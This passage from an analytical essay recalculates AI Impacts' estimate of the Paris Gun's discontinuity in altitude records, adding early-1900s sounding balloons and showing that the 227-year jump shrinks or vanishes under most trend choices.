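The Avalon measurements allow a rough estimate of the error in height. Carpenter reports a pressure of 23 mm of mercury at 23,870 m, with a temperature of about −52°C. At that temperature, pressure falls to roughly 37% of its value with every 6.5 km of height, so at 37,700 m it would be a little under 3 mm. If the barometer on the Pavia balloon read 1 mm too low, the true height was about 2 km less than reported.

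Copying mistakes can be just as large. The caption to one of Carpenter's photographs converts 23,870 m to 94,716 feet, which is about 28,900 m. The pressures he gives show that the figure in metres is correct. He reports 89 mm at 15,228 m. At the recorded temperatures, a fall from 89 mm to 23 mm corresponds to a climb of about 8.5 km, which puts the top of the flight near 23,700 m.

An error of 2 km, or even 5 km, in the recorded height of the Pavia balloon would not restore the original finding. The Paris Gun would be a large jump again only if that height were about 7.5 km too high, which would mean the barometer read less than 3 mm when the true pressure was nearly 9 mm. The balloons at Huron and Avalon also bring the gun's jump below a hundred years.

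### Recalculating the jump

Any of these later balloons would have replaced Max as the record holder. Since the 227-year figure uses Max's 16,960 m as the record in 1914, all of them must be missing from the series. AI Impacts last updated the study in March 2021 and kept the same six jumps.

The results below are calculated from the heights above and were not published by AI Impacts. Since Max no longer counts as a record, the old trend rises from 2,700 m in December 1783 to the French balloons' 15,240 m in 1893, or about 114 m a year. The table shows the gun's jump for each possible previous record and for three ways of setting the rate.

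| Record before the gun | Rate fixed at 114 m a year | Rate averaged from 1783 | Rate averaged from 1893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huron, 30,400 m in 1910 | 96 years | 47 years | 6 years |
| Avalon, 32,643 m in 1913 | 80 years | 37 years | 7 years |
| Pavia, 37,000 m in early 1914 | 42 years | 16 years | 1 year |
| Pavia, 37,700 m in 1912 | 34 years | 11 years | None |

The gun is not a large jump in any of these cases. The jump is 11 to 16 years, which is barely moderate, if we include the Pavia balloon and average the rate from 1783, the method closest to what AI Impacts did. Under an exponential trend from 1783, the jump is no more than about three years.

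The starting date in the last column follows from AI Impacts' rule of starting a new trend after two jumps in a row. At the rates averaged from 1783, the Huron balloon is a jump of about 115 years and the Pavia balloon a further jump of about 32 years. A researcher following the rule would therefore judge the gun against progress since 1893, and would have expected an even higher record by 1918.

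A reasonable objection is that the rapid rise in balloon altitudes since 1893 had apparently stopped by the time the gun fired, since Puig says that no sounding balloon had beaten Gamba's by 1932. Extending the rise to 1918 predicts a height of nearly 45,000 m, which balloons did not reach in the next twenty years. But the objection relies on knowledge that nobody had in 1918. The safest conclusion is that the gun's jump in overall altitude was small or didn't exist.

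The Huron jump of 115 years is probably too large as well. It comes from comparing a 1910 balloon directly with the 1893 balloons, but there were other flights in between. Puig mentions that Prince Albert of Monaco launched balloons over the Atlantic that sometimes reached 20,000 m, though he gives no dates. If one of them flew between 1893 and 1910, the Huron jump falls below a hundred years.

### Fast progress over 25 years

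Counting the balloons changes which inventions get the credit, but progress was still unusually fast. From 1893 to 1918 the altitude record rose by 27,060 m. At the old rate of 114 m a year, that would have taken about 237 years, roughly 210 more than it did. If the figure of 37,700 m is right, balloons account for 83% of the rise and the Paris Gun for 17%.

The 210 extra years average between eight and nine per calendar year. AI Impacts had argued from the average that at least one year must have contained more than fifty, but with the correct starting height, the same argument doesn't guarantee even a year with more than ten. If the old trend starts with Robertson's flight in 1803, the old rate is 88 m a year and the period contains about 281 extra years, which raises the average slightly, to 11 per calendar year.

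AI Impacts reasoned better about a later gap in the same series. Its researchers weren't confident that they had every record-breaking rocket between 1946 and 1957. But the total progress over those years was unsurprising, so no single year could have contained much surprising progress. Their main doubt was about the final record, set by the Soviet R-7 missile. They thought the missile couldn't have gone above 3,000 km, and that even this height would add only four years of surprising progress.

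The same check on the period from 1893 to 1918 would have given the opposite result. There were about 210 extra years to explain, so any records missing from that period could matter a great deal, and it needed a search for every kind of object that could go that high.

### The effect on the V-2

AI Impacts counts the V-2 flight of October 1942 as a 120-year jump in the altitude record. The V-2 climbed 42,700 m higher than the Paris Gun's shell, and the calculation compares this gain with the average rate from 1783 to 1918, 295 m a year. Adding the weather balloons doesn't change that average, because it depends only on the first and last records and the balloons all fall between them.

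The balloons give a researcher more reason to start the trend in 1893. The rate from then until 1918 is nearly 1,100 m a year, which reduces the V-2's jump to about 15 years. So whether the V-2 counts as a large jump also depends on the choice of trend.

The older trend seems easier to defend. By 1942 the altitude record had stood for 24 years, and the only known class of object whose maximum altitude had once risen quickly had apparently stopped improving. A forecaster in 1941 who looked at the whole history would have had little reason to expect a rise of 1,100 m a year. But the steep trend can't be dismissed entirely, and the V-2 is at least a moderate jump under either trend.

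Adding the balloons makes the V-2 jump of 1944 larger. The 11-year figure comes from an exponential trend that starts with Max at 16,960 m in 1914 and ends at 85,000 m in 1942. Max was far below the real record in 1914, so this trend overstates growth. If the trend starts with the Pavia balloon in 1912 instead, growth is only about 2.7% a year and the jump rises to about 25 years. If it starts in 1893, the jump is about 19 years.

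### Why the search missed the balloons

The researchers worried about overlooking military guns, but the altitude records they missed came from published scientific work. Small newspapers in New Zealand reported the Pavia flight, and Carpenter refers readers to accounts of the Avalon launches in the *Monthly Weather Review*. These records were not secret, so estimating the number of secret projects would not have helped.

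In describing its data, AI Impacts noted that Wikipedia's list included some unmanned balloons, but wasn't sure whether the list was meant to include them all. The researchers had the same doubt about cannon projectiles, so they searched for those separately. They didn't do the same for unmanned balloons, but according to the caption, their chart should contain most balloon records since 1783.

They also said they couldn't think of any other type of object that might have gone higher than flights and military projectiles. Sounding balloons fell within a category that the researchers thought they had already covered, which may be why nobody looked for them. By contrast, AI Impacts admits that it didn't immediately think to search for anything like the pellets of 1957, and might easily have missed them if it had considered only space probes.

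A search for altitude records might have failed anyway, because the people who launched these balloons cared more about the weather. The Kaipara and Waitemata Echo gives the height of the Pavia balloon in its first sentence, but says the most remarkable finding from such flights was that the air has two distinct layers. A search for "sounding balloon" or "meteorograph" would have had a better chance than one for "highest object".

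Omitting the sounding balloons also distorted the history of who held the record. AI Impacts concludes that every altitude record between the balloons of the 1800s and the space rockets of the 1950s appears to have come from a German military effort. But if sounding balloons are counted, American and Italian scientists held the record from 1910 at the latest until the Paris Gun fired in 1918.

Adding the balloons to the series makes an unknown military gun much less of a concern. When the record was Max's 16,960 m, a slightly better naval gun would have changed the series. After the Pavia flight, a secret gun would have needed to fire more than twice as high as Max to change it.

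### What can be said for the original finding

AI Impacts' result looks much better if the metric includes only projectiles. Guns and balloons do different jobs, and someone studying progress in artillery would have no reason to combine their altitude records. Some sources already separate these records. Guinness World Records' *Highest altitude reached by a gun-fired projectile* lists a 180 km shot in Arizona in 1966, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) covers only heights reached by people.

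AI Impacts did not collect enough early gun heights to calculate a jump for projectiles alone, but two later heights are enough to set a limit on its size. Max reached 16,960 m in 1914, and the Paris Gun went 25,340 m higher four years later. For the jump to equal less than a hundred years of earlier progress, gun heights would have to have been rising by more than 243 m a year before 1914. At that rate, they would have risen from zero to Max's height in 70 years. Any straight-line trend that starts before about 1844 therefore makes the Paris Gun a jump of more than a hundred years, even if the trend starts at zero height.

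An exponential trend has no such limit, because the earliest height can be arbitrarily small and the growth rate correspondingly high. The result also assumes that no important gun is missing, and the worry about military secrecy is justified here. If the trend starts in 1800, an unknown gun would have to have reached at least about 22,500 m in 1916, a third higher than Max, to bring the Paris Gun's jump below a hundred years. AI Impacts thought it could have missed guns similar to Max but not ones that reached much higher. A gun that reached a third higher is close to the limit of what it thought it could have missed, so its search for projectiles matters more for this narrower series than for the one it was meant to support.

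Another way to defend the jump is to include only objects of at least 100 kg. The Paris Gun's shell weighed 106 kg, while a hydrogen balloon six feet across can lift less than 4 kg, including its own fabric, so the sounding balloons drop out. Both ends of the original trend remain, because the hydrogen balloon of 1783 carried a person and Max fired a far heavier shell than the Paris Gun's. As long as no other heavy object went higher before the gun, the jump is 227 years again.

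Both defences change the question after the answer is known. AI Impacts set out to cover any man-made object, and its series includes centimetre-sized pellets. It can't exclude balloons for being too light and still count the pellets as the 1957 jump. A researcher who wants a series for heavy objects or for projectiles should report it as a separate trend, with its own search for missing entries.

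For the original metric, the correction also slightly changes the project's overall results. The Paris Gun is one of the project's 14 robust large jumps and the only one in the altitude series. Without it, the number of trends with at least one such jump falls from 12 of 38 (32%) to 11 (29%).
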